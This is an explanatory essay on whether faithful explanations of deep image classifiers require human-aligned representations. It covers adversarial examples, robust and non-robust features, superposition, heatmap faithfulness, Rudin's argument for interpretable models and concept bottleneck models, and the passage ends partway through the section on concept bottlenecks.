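# Does Interpreting a Deep Classifier Require Human-Aligned Representations?

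## What a deep classifier learns and what it means to explain it

A deep classifier is a neural network that uses many layers of simple arithmetic to assign an input to one of a fixed set of labels. Much of the research on explaining these networks uses image classifiers, usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs with 1,000 labels. Vision networks now support clinical decisions and automated driving, and Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that users in these settings often need to understand what a model is responding to. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation can be both true of the network and intelligible to a person, because a network can classify very well using patterns that mean nothing to people.

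### From pixels to a label

A network that classifies photographs as "dog" or "cat" receives a photograph of a dog on a lawn as a list of numbers. At 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the list has 150,528 numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by learned weights, adds them up, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns every negative number into zero. Each resulting number is the activation of one unit, or neuron. In InceptionV1, a much-studied image classifier from 2014, some units in the early layers respond to curves at a particular angle. Later layers combine these curves into larger patterns. The network's representation of the photograph is the set of activations it uses to make its prediction.

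The last step is short. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, write it for two labels as

C(x) = sign(b + w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …)

where x is the image, b is a constant, and each f is a feature with its own weight w. A positive total means "dog" and a negative one "cat". A feature here is a function that turns an image into a number, and the features that matter are those whose value a classifier can use to predict the label. How furry the image looks would qualify. So would some faint regularity in the pixels that nobody has ever named. Inside the network, a feature shows up as the activation of a single unit or as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activation across several units.

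Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider a narrower definition, in which features are properties people can understand. They hesitate to adopt it because a network might find something real that nobody understands yet, such as a chemical structure that the protein-folding program AlphaFold might discover. They also have doubts about the wide definition, since it admits arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car" alongside "cat" and "car". The wide definition is still the safer starting point for asking whether explanation requires human-aligned representations, because a definition limited to what people understand would settle the question by definition.

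### What training for accuracy rewards

Engineers train a classifier by adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels of the training images. Nothing in the ordinary loss refers to human eyesight. If long ears, a wet nose and a barely visible grain in the fur all go with the label "dog", each can lower the loss, and training will favour whichever features predict well. Ilyas and colleagues point out that ears and tails have no special status among the many predictive features.

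People tend to recognise objects by shape rather than texture. Researchers have tested this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) gives the human score as 0.96, where 1 means always going by shape. Training a classifier for accuracy alone does not build in that preference.

Humans may be unable to perceive some predictive patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that human eyes may not be sharp enough, or that human minds may be unable to take in a pattern spread thinly across the whole image. The paper also asks whether people would use these features in their own categories if they could recognise them. If they would, the features seem strange partly because human eyesight happens to be limited.

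Researchers came to suspect such patterns through adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, usually imperceptibly, to make a classifier get them wrong. To make one from the dog photograph, an attacker works out how the loss for the label "cat" varies with each pixel value, nudges each pixel in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats, keeping the total change under a small limit. The picture still looks like the same dog on the same lawn, but the network now labels it "cat". Researchers disagree about why this works. The attack may flip features that really predict the label, or it may exploit a flaw in the network.

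Adversarial training is a common defence. In place of the ordinary loss L(x, y) for an image x with label y, it minimises the average of

max L(x + δ, y)

where the maximum runs over every permitted small change δ. In practice, each training step first searches for the most damaging change to the dog photograph and then adjusts the weights so that the network still answers "dog". A feature that such a change can flip is no longer worth relying on. The network therefore comes to depend more on robust features, which stay predictive under small adversarial perturbations, and less on non-robust features, which predict well on ordinary images but do not survive the attack. For this reason researchers report two figures for a classifier: its standard accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that it labels correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share that it labels correctly after an attacker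 has perturbed them.

### Three senses of "interpretable"

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that researchers use "interpretability" for several distinct ideas, often without saying which. In the strictest sense, a model is interpretable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the prediction. Nobody can do that for a network with 150,528 inputs and millions of weights. Other kinds of model can have the same problem, and Lipton notes that a deep enough decision tree or a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

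In a less demanding sense, explaining a classifier requires only that a person understand its individual features, and so could say that one direction represents fur and another represents floppy ears. Colin and colleagues test this by showing people nine images that strongly activate a feature, with maps of where it activates, and a synthetic image that activates it as much as possible. Some participants then click on the spot in a new photograph where they expect the feature to appear. Others describe the feature in their own words.

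Another test is whether a person can predict the model's output. In forward simulation, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes, people see an input and an explanation, but not the model, and guess what the model will output. One ordinary classifier in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues labelled 95.3% of test images correctly, so a person who named every object correctly would have predicted its answers 95.3% of the time without an explanation. To distinguish understanding the model from recognizing the objects, a test needs images that the model mislabels.

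Explaining a classifier in one sense does not guarantee explaining it in the others. A person might understand every feature in the dog network and still fail to predict its output on a hard photograph, because the output depends on the weighted sum of hundreds of features.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Many explanations of image classifiers are heatmaps, which colour the regions of a picture that supposedly mattered most. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" and the heatmap highlights the ears, but the prediction depends on the texture of the fur. The explanation is plausible, because it makes sense to people, who use ears to help tell dogs from cats. But it is not faithful, because it misidentifies what the prediction depends on.

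Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim that researchers can test. In one test, called erasure, researchers remove the parts the heatmap marks as important and see whether the prediction changes. In the invented case, the network still predicts "dog" when someone blurs the ears, but not when they smooth the fur and leave the outline of the ears sharp. The result doesn't depend on how convincing the heatmap looked, and Jacovi and Goldberg insist that it should not. If people could judge by looking whether an explanation was faithful, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

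Heatmaps are also limited because they show which part of an image a network uses but not what it detects there. For example, fur covers a dog's ears, so a heatmap could mark exactly the region this network uses and still mislead a viewer, who sees the shape of an ear where the network's features carry only texture.

How much faithfulness matters depends on how the explanation is used. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. They also doubt that perfect faithfulness is attainable, since an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They would prefer that researchers measure degrees of faithfulness and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a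 given task or kind of input.

### When features share a neuron

Explaining a network feature by feature requires finding the features first. Elhage and colleagues describe an "ideal" ImageNet classifier in which each neuron would respond to one visual feature, such as a dog snout. Some neurons in real networks behave this way, but others respond to several things with no obvious connection. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them in overlapping directions.

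Suppose two neurons have to represent three features: fur, car grilles and printed lettering. Fur sets the pair of activations to (0.5, 0.87), a grille sets it to (0.5, −0.87), and lettering sets it to (−1, 0). The first neuron has the same activation for fur and a grille, so a researcher who looked at it alone would struggle to interpret it. The next layer can still distinguish them. To detect fur, it multiplies each activation by the corresponding value for fur and adds the results, which gives about 1 for an image with fur and about −0.5 for one with a grille. A function that changes negative numbers to zero then removes the false signal from the grille. The method works less well on a photograph of a dog in front of a car, where fur and grille would each register at half strength.

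Superposition therefore helps only when features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing this overlap. It is a second model, which researchers train to rewrite a network's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, writes the decomposition of an activation vector a as

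a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction in the dictionary and each f measures how strongly that direction is active. A penalty during training keeps most of the f values at zero. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side, and Gorton's autoencoder appeared to split it into a general boundary feature and a fur-boundary feature. Another neuron, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, came apart into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature that shrank as the penalty rose. Gorton presents these as examples from an early report, with no systematic count behind them.

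An interpretable dictionary of features does not prove that the network uses those features. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that heatmap methods and sparse autoencoders can both produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

The case for superposition has been challenged. Its best-known example is an image-model neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread such neurons, and that flaws in InceptionV1's architecture and weak tools had made its later layers look incoherent. Cammarata says that after ordinary architectural improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary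 of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both, while Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

Evidence from language models partly supports Cammarata. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a model can be hard to understand as a whole even if its individual neurons are readable. According to inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, keeping predictions nearly unchanged takes about twenty times as many neurons per word fragment in the largest model of one family as in the smallest. Whichever side is right about neurons, a cleanly separated feature may not be one that any person recognises.

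### What "human-aligned" can mean

A human-aligned representation is one that matches some measured human behaviour, and researchers have measured quite different behaviours. Four kinds of match come up most often in the argument over explanation:

- The network may share people's indifference to imperceptible change, so that it labels the dog photograph the same way before and after an attack.
- It may rely on the same regions of the image as people do. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, draw on a collection of about 500,000 human attention maps for this comparison.
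- Its representation may reproduce human similarity judgments. In a common test, people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. Colin and colleagues separate coarse judgments, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, from fine ones, such as how alike two species of butterfly are.
- Its features may correspond to concepts that people have words for, such as "floppy ears". Engineers can force this with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts human-named concepts and then predicts the label from those alone.

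A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Ahlert and colleagues compared the scores of 42 models across many measures and found that overlap with human image regions had no significant correlation with any of the others. Across a larger set of 80 models and 69 measures, the average correlation between measures was only 0.198. That average includes comparisons with recordings from primate brains as well as with behaviour. The behavioural measures correlate more strongly with each other, especially where they share a dataset.

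Agreeing with people also differs from being correct. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compares models' labels for silhouettes with both the true class and the most common answer among ten human observers, and finds that the two scores diverge. A claim that alignment makes a classifier easier to explain therefore means little unless it specifies which human behaviour the classifier matches.

### The dispute

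Some sceptics hold that good models must be hard to interpret. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. The narrower dispute is over what to do about predictive features that mean nothing to people.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that while a model relies on non-robust features, we cannot expect explanations of it to be both faithful and meaningful to humans. They propose building human priors, or preferences about which features to use, into training. A second position is that classifiers should reason with concepts people already have, as concept bottleneck models do. A third is that classifiers should be free to use any predictive features, and people should adapt to them. Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position*, proposes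 using a model's representations to teach its human interpreters new concepts. People would learn to recognize an unfamiliar pattern in the dog's fur, much as medical students learn to see signs on an X-ray that previously meant nothing to them.

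## The view that explanation fails unless training imposes human priors

This dispute began in May 2019, when Ilyas and five colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that adversarial attacks flip features that help a network classify unmodified photographs. On this account, the strange patterns in the attacks are among the network's true features, and an explanation that leaves them out misses part of how the network gets its answers right. Earlier work had mostly treated adversarial examples as aberrations. Perhaps networks overfitted a limited set of training images, or perhaps images have so many dimensions that a small change in some direction will always fool a classifier. In that case, the network's true features might be sensible, and the aberrations merely made them hard to find.

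### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two labels, y = +1 (say, dog) and y = −1 (cat). They first rescale every feature f so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all the images, which makes features on different scales comparable. Their definitions are then:

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ. E stands for the average over labelled images, so the feature has to run high for dogs and low for cats.
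- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where inf takes the lowest value over every change δ in a permitted set Δ(x). An adversary picks the most damaging change for each image, and the average must still come out positive.
- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

In an invented example, ear length averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1 within each species. Fur grain averages +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each species. Across both species, ear length has a variance of 1² + 1² = 2, and grain has a variance of 0.05² + 0.1² = 0.0125. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation across both species gives ear length a usefulness of 1/√2, or about 0.71, and grain a usefulness of 0.1/√0.0125, or about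 0.89. Grain is therefore the more useful feature, although the difference between its averages is one-tenth as large.

If an adversary can shift either measurement by up to 0.2, the usefulness of ear length drops from 0.71 to (1 − 0.2)/√2, about 0.57, so it is still robustly useful. The usefulness of grain drops to (0.1 − 0.2)/√0.0125, about −0.89, so grain now predicts the wrong animal as well as it used to predict the right one.

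In the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, −E[y · (b + Σ w·f(x))], a feature's contribution depends only on how useful it is for predicting the label, so ordinary training favours fine-grained patterns when they predict it well. Human judgement enters the definitions only through Δ, the set of changes to the input that somebody has decided should not matter. A feature is robust if it remains useful under those changes.

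### A training set with the non-robust features filtered out

If non-robust features in photographs make networks vulnerable, ordinary training on photographs without those features should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Nobody knows how to delete non-robust features directly, so they used a network to filter them out.

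They began by adversarially training a network. For each training photograph x, they recorded g(x), the activations in the last layer before the output. They then picked another training photograph at random, whatever its class, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps to minimise

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖

which is the distance between the activations for the adjusted picture x′ and those for x. Finally, they gave x′ the label of x.

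Suppose x shows a frog and the random starting picture shows a truck. The finished picture has approximately the frog's value for every feature the robust network uses. If the adjustment leaves the other features alone, as the method assumes, they keep their values from the truck picture. Those values carry no information about the label because the starting pictures were random.

They called the result a "robustified" training set, trained a new network on it in the ordinary way, and tested that network on the original test photographs. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, and the attacks could change these by a total distance of 0.25 or 0.5. A distance of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by less than 0.01.

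| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, distance 0.25 | Robust accuracy, distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The researchers made the control set with the same procedure but used an ordinary network as the filter. Training on it gave almost no robustness, so the procedure itself does not create robustness. They also got the same pattern when they trained networks of a different design from the filter, which makes it unlikely that the pictures had only encoded the filter's weights. They then retested the robustified result with much stronger attacks, of up to 2,500 steps, in case a weak attack had led them to overestimate its robustness.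 Robust accuracy at distance 0.25 levelled off at about 48%.

That is well short of the 82.5% from adversarial training. Part of the gap arises because the robustified pictures differ from real photographs. On robustified versions of the test photographs, the network's robust accuracy was 62.5%. Ordinary training on the original photographs gives only 4.5%, so changing just the training pictures made the network more robust. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) presents this as a counterexample to any claim that a particular architecture or training algorithm makes networks vulnerable whatever the dataset.

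The pictures in the control set tend to look like the random starting photographs, so a person looking through them would see trucks labelled "frog" and horses labelled "ship". A network trained on this set still classified 87.7% of real photographs correctly.

### Two training sets that look mislabelled

The group's best-known experiment isolates this effect. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training photograph, then made a small adversarial perturbation, at most 0.5 in distance for CIFAR-10, so that an ordinary network assigned the photograph to that class. They labelled each perturbed photograph with its target class and trained a new network only on these photographs. To a person, a cat labelled "deer" in this training set still looks like a cat with the wrong label. They tested the new network on unmodified, correctly labelled photographs.

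They chose the targets in two ways. In the random-target set, each photograph's target was a class drawn at random. In the fixed-target set, it was the class listed after the photograph's own, so every cat was assigned "deer" and every dog "frog". They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect.

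| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. With random targets, the visible animal or vehicle doesn't predict the label, so whatever the network learned must have come from the perturbations. This doesn't quite prove that it learned non-robust features, because, as Engstrom and colleagues point out, the perturbations can also shift robust features slightly. Suppose a robust feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. The attack can't turn a dog's value into a cat's, but it can make the pictures labelled "cat" score slightly higher on average than those labelled "dog". A network could learn this small difference and then do well on real photographs, where the same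 feature appears at full strength.

They designed the fixed-target set to close the loophole. In that set, the visible object predicts the training label perfectly, but that label is wrong on the test set. A network that learned to recognise cats by their robust features would label them deer, and one that did this for every class would score 0%. A nudge of 0.1 cannot reverse that association. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%, even though it is lower.

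Two further checks support this reading. The fixed-target network scored 16.2% when the group tested it against the shifted labels, with cats counted as deer, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible objects. The group also rebuilt the fixed-target set using perturbations made against an adversarially trained network. These rarely change that network's prediction, so they should add few non-robust features. The network trained on this version scored 65.5% on the shifted labels and only 5.8% on the correct ones, so mislabelling alone does not produce the effect. The same substitution in the random-target set gave 25.2%, which is above chance and suggests that some robust information leaked in.

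The 64.4% score on restricted ImageNet is not clearly more impressive than the 43.7% on CIFAR-10, because dog breeds make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in the restricted dataset. Unless the test set was balanced, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. That probably does not explain the fixed-target result, because the fixed shift gives the dog photographs a different label, which becomes the most common one in training.

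A Reddit user suspected that the features might work only on one particular test set. Ilyas, replying as andrew_ilyas, tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers had collected separately to check for this problem. The random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-target network 44%.

If non-robust features are properties of the photographs, different networks should learn the same ones, which would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50 network. The architectures that learned more from this set were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

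### A case with exact answers

Ear length and fur grain fit a simple model in which Ilyas and colleagues could calculate what robust training does. Each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points. The dogs' cloud has mean μ, the cats' cloud has mean −μ, and the two share a covariance Σ, which records how widely the features spread. The most accurate classifier is

C(x) = sign(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ)

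When the features vary independently, this rule gives each one a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. The means are μ = (1, 0.1) and the variances are 1 and 0.0025, so ear length gets a weight of 1 and grain gets a weight of 40. For a dog, the weighted sum averages 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. The sum is positive 98.7% of the time.

Shifting the grain by 0.2 against the label lowers the average by 8, to −3, and accuracy falls to about 9%. A classifier that used only ear length would be about 84% accurate, or about 79% if an adversary shifted ear length by 0.2.

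Robust training fits the means and covariance to points that an adversary has already moved. The learned means stay the same, but for small enough perturbations the learned covariance becomes

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and λ shrinks as the adversary's budget grows. The middle term adds the same variance to every feature. That is negligible for ear length and enormous for grain. With λ = 20, which corresponds to a typical perturbation of about 0.2, the learned standard deviation of ear length rises from 1 to 1.05, while that of grain rises from 0.05 to 0.25. The classifier behaves as if grain were a much noisier signal than it is, and grain's weight relative to ear length drops from 40 to about 1.8.

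| Classifier | Unmodified | Grain shifted by 0.2 | Ear length shifted by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 98.7% | 9.0% | 98.4% |
| Robustly trained, λ = 20 | 87.9% | 79.4% | 83.4% |
| Ear length only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 78.8% |

The model simplifies the attack, because its adversary makes each point look as improbable as possible for its own class, which is not quite the same as pushing it towards the other class. It still shows where the vulnerability comes from. A shift of 0.2 uses the same amount of the adversary's budget in either feature, but it is a fifth of a standard deviation in ear length and four standard deviations in grain. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, an attack does the least damage when the data spread equally in every direction, so that a shift of a given size is always the same number of standard deviations.

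This is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon. The small perturbation budget reflects what people fail to notice, and robust training combines that human standard with what the network learns from the data. They describe this as enforcing a prior on the learned features. Robust training can also align the classifier's gradients more closely with the direction from one class to the other. It lowers accuracy in this example, but they also construct a similar one in which it doesn't.

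### The step to interpretability

Ilyas and colleagues move from these results to their conclusion about explanation in only a few sentences. Written out as steps, the argument runs:

1. Ordinary classifiers rely on non-robust features.
2. People cannot understand non-robust features.
3. A faithful explanation must mention the features that a classifier relies on.
4. So no explanation of a classifier can be both faithful and meaningful to people, unless training changes which features it relies on.

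The experiments test premise 1. They show that networks can classify real photographs using non-robust features alone, and that they learn such features even when robust ones offer an easier but misleading answer. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical researchers reproduced the mislabelled-set results. One of them, Nakkiran (2019), also built adversarial examples that carry no useful features, in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. The group that ran the original experiments replied that it had never claimed such examples could not exist. Premise 1 requires only that some attacks exploit real features. Six years later, Gorton and Lewis (2025) observed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there was still no consensus on why adversarial examples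 exist.

It is much less clear how heavily an ordinary network relies on these features. One Reddit commenter noted that an adversarially trained network loses only a few points of standard accuracy, which suggests that robust features account for most of that accuracy. andrew_ilyas replied that this shows what a network can do when confined to robust features, but not what it does when both kinds are available. He considered the fixed-target network better evidence, since it scored 43.7% on correct labels and 16.2% on shifted ones. But an attack had strengthened the non-robust features in that network's training pictures until the first network confidently gave the target label. These features may be weaker in unaltered photographs, so the comparison probably overstates how much they contribute to ordinary predictions.

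Premise 2 is an assumption. The paper's abstract describes the features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but the "thus" doesn't follow from the definitions. A feature is non-robust if a permitted change can flip it, which doesn't determine whether anyone can understand it. The paper reports no experiment in which people studied a non-robust feature and tried to say what it was.

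Ilyas gave a counterexample to the general claim on Reddit. If an adversary may change an image's background, "sky" is a non-robust feature for telling planes from dogs, because the adversary can replace the sky with a lawn, yet everyone understands sky. Ilyas used the example to show that non-robustness depends on the set of permitted changes, Δ, and added that people probably cannot see the patterns when the pixel budget is very small. Premise 2 therefore has to be limited to small, imperceptible pixel changes, for which it is more plausible.

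Even then, people can understand things they cannot perceive. A parent's hand on a child's forehead may not detect half a degree of fever, but the parent understands temperature and can read a thermometer. Nobody could see a grain difference of 0.2 in the invented example, yet "the fur is slightly coarser" would be a clear explanation, and a magnified picture might make the difference visible. Real non-robust features may instead be patterns spread over thousands of pixels, with no short description. Ilyas and colleagues have shown that people overlook these features, but not that people could not learn them.

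A robust feature isn't necessarily interpretable, because it can survive every small perturbation and still be a strange mixture of shapes that no one can name. Removing the non-robust features could therefore remove one obstacle to explanation and leave others. Ilyas and colleagues say that interpretable models will require human priors in training, but this leaves open whether priors other than robustness are also needed.

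Premise 3 follows from what "faithful" means, so no experiment could test it. Its force depends on how complete an explanation has to be. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which allows an explanation to report the ears and fur, omit a faint speckle, and still be accurate enough for the job. One Reddit commenter asked whether an explanation would still be worthwhile if it was unfaithful 10% of the time. Another drew a comparison to a regression with 100 inputs, where an analyst reports only the few large coefficients. An attack that drives the inputs with small coefficients to extreme values proves that the model uses them, but not that the analyst misdescribed the model. This commenter wanted the group to remove the features from the ordinary network and measure how far its performance fell.

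A third commenter argued that non-robust features rarely change a prediction outside a deliberate attack, so leaving them out is usually harmless. andrew_ilyas did not dispute that this might be acceptable for some purposes, and said that whether hiding them is good or bad is a separate debate. A summary without them might be enough for someone checking whether a network classifies an image by the animal or the lawn, but it would be useless to a security team deciding whether an attacker could fool the classifier.

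The conclusion follows from the premises for complete explanations. If a faithful explanation may omit minor features, the conclusion holds only where the non-robust features are too important to omit. Ayonrinde proposes teaching people to recognise such features, and the conclusion would no longer hold once they could.

### Explanation methods that tidy the picture

Ilyas and colleagues also criticize existing methods, many of which build in assumptions about what a good picture looks like. They say these assumptions hide features that are meaningful and predictive for the model. Their examples include *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) and a technique that cleans up heatmaps by averaging over noisy copies of the image.

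Feature visualization tries to show what a neuron responds to. Software starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. Left to itself, this usually produces a mess of fine, nonsensical patterns that activate the neuron strongly. *Feature Visualization* links these patterns to adversarial examples and describes three families of remedy:

- Frequency penalties discourage sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the picture at each step. They suppress noise, but they also suppress real edges.
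- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the picture slightly before each step, so that only patterns which survive such changes build up.
- Learned priors use a second model, trained on real images, to keep the result realistic. They give the most photographic pictures, though it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior.

The criticism applies especially to transformation robustness. This method keeps only patterns that survive small changes, so if a network relies on features that small changes can flip, the method will tend to leave them out. The picture will look cleaner, and a viewer may think the network's features are cleaner too.

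Olah and colleagues tidied away the fine patterns because they describe them as a kind of cheating, a way of activating neurons that does not occur in real life. They also trace part of the noise to layers that skip across the image, which leave a checkerboard in the gradients used to adjust it. If the noise is an artefact of the search, removing it hides nothing that the network uses on real photographs.

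The mislabelled training sets weaken this defence but do not refute it. Perturbations found by a similar search did carry information about real photographs, but they targeted a network's final label, whereas feature visualization usually targets a single neuron or channel. Ilyas and colleagues did not test whether the noise discarded from feature visualizations predicts anything. Much of the same group later made the charge more cautiously. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues write that cleaning up a visualization comes "potentially at the cost" of suppressing useful features.

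### What training would have to impose

Mądry states the group's conclusion most bluntly in the lecture slides *Are All Features Created Equal?*: "No hope for interpretable models without intervention at training time". The intervention need not be adversarial training. The robustified set achieved part of the effect by changing the data, and andrew_ilyas suggested that engineers might design architectures that cannot detect the unwanted features. Convolutional networks are a precedent, because they apply the same small filters all over an image, which builds in the assumption that a dog is the same sort of thing in the left corner as in the right.

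Engstrom and colleagues propose choosing Δ to match changes that people ignore, so that training makes the network insensitive to them. To test the effect on representations, they took two unrelated photographs and adjusted the pixels of one until its last-layer activations nearly matched those of the other. With an ordinary network, the adjusted photograph hardly changed in appearance, so two pictures with nothing visibly in common had almost the same representation. With an adversarially trained network, the adjusted photograph came to resemble its target, and they could get close to the target's activations only by allowing pixel changes far larger than any perturbation used in training.

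That is good evidence that robust training brings a network's measure of similarity closer to a person's. It is weaker evidence about whether the network can be explained, since a person might find the same pictures similar and still be unable to say what any one of the network's features represents.

Others have reached a similar conclusion without premise 2. In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas notes that a complicated but reversible transformation can scramble a network's representation without changing any of its outputs. Because training rewards only the outputs, it doesn't guarantee that the internal features will be readable, so Srinivas would constrain them during training, for instance by making the model smoother. This argument would apply even if people could understand every non-robust feature. However, it shows only that readable features are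 not guaranteed, not that they are absent.

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a field divided between those who think only models designed to be explained can be explained and those who think black-box models can be explained afterwards. Ilyas and Mądry side with the first camp but ask for less than some of its members do. They would keep the deep network and restrict the features it can use.

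Adversarial training against small pixel changes only weakly restricts which features a classifier uses. Mądry's slides mention a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a tumour malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it. Anyone can recognise a ruler, but no imperceptible perturbation will erase one, so this training does not discourage the network from using it. Making the diagnosis depend on the mole requires a more specific prior.

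## The view that classifiers should reason with concepts people already use

One way to prevent a skin-cancer classifier from relying on a ruler in the photo is to choose beforehand which features it may use, such as the mole's width, colour and border, and build it so that it can use nothing else. Rudin (2018) made the best-known argument for understandable models of this kind in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, mostly with court and medical records in mind. Other researchers have since tried to build such models for images, which is much harder.

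### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin objects to explaining a black box after the fact, usually with a second, simpler model that imitates it. Such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it reproduced every computation of the black box, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin rejects even explanations that are right 90% of the time, because a user who cannot tell which 10% are wrong cannot rely on any particular explanation.

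An imitation can also match a model's outputs while using different inputs. COMPAS is proprietary software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation can use race to reproduce the scores of a model that never receives it. Rudin also criticises heatmaps, showing two for the same photograph of a Siberian husky that look essentially the same, although one gives the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute".

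Rudin would instead use models that people can follow directly. On records from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project on New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading its models and correcting the data problems it found. Rudin also suspects that most problems have many equally accurate models, including some that people can read.

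The argument has limits when applied to image classifiers. It concerns high-stakes decisions, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, counts classifying images on the internet among the low-stakes uses. The argument's strongest evidence also comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. Individual pixel values have no such meaning, so applying the argument to photographs requires first turning the pixels into meaningful columns. Rudin also accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision.

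### From image to concepts to label

A concept bottleneck model does this inside the network. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed that engineers can convert an ordinary deep classifier by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to predict its concept. The model then computes

ŷ = f(g(x))

where g is a deep network that turns an image x into concept values, and f is a small model that turns those values into a predicted label ŷ. The image can affect the label only through the concept values.

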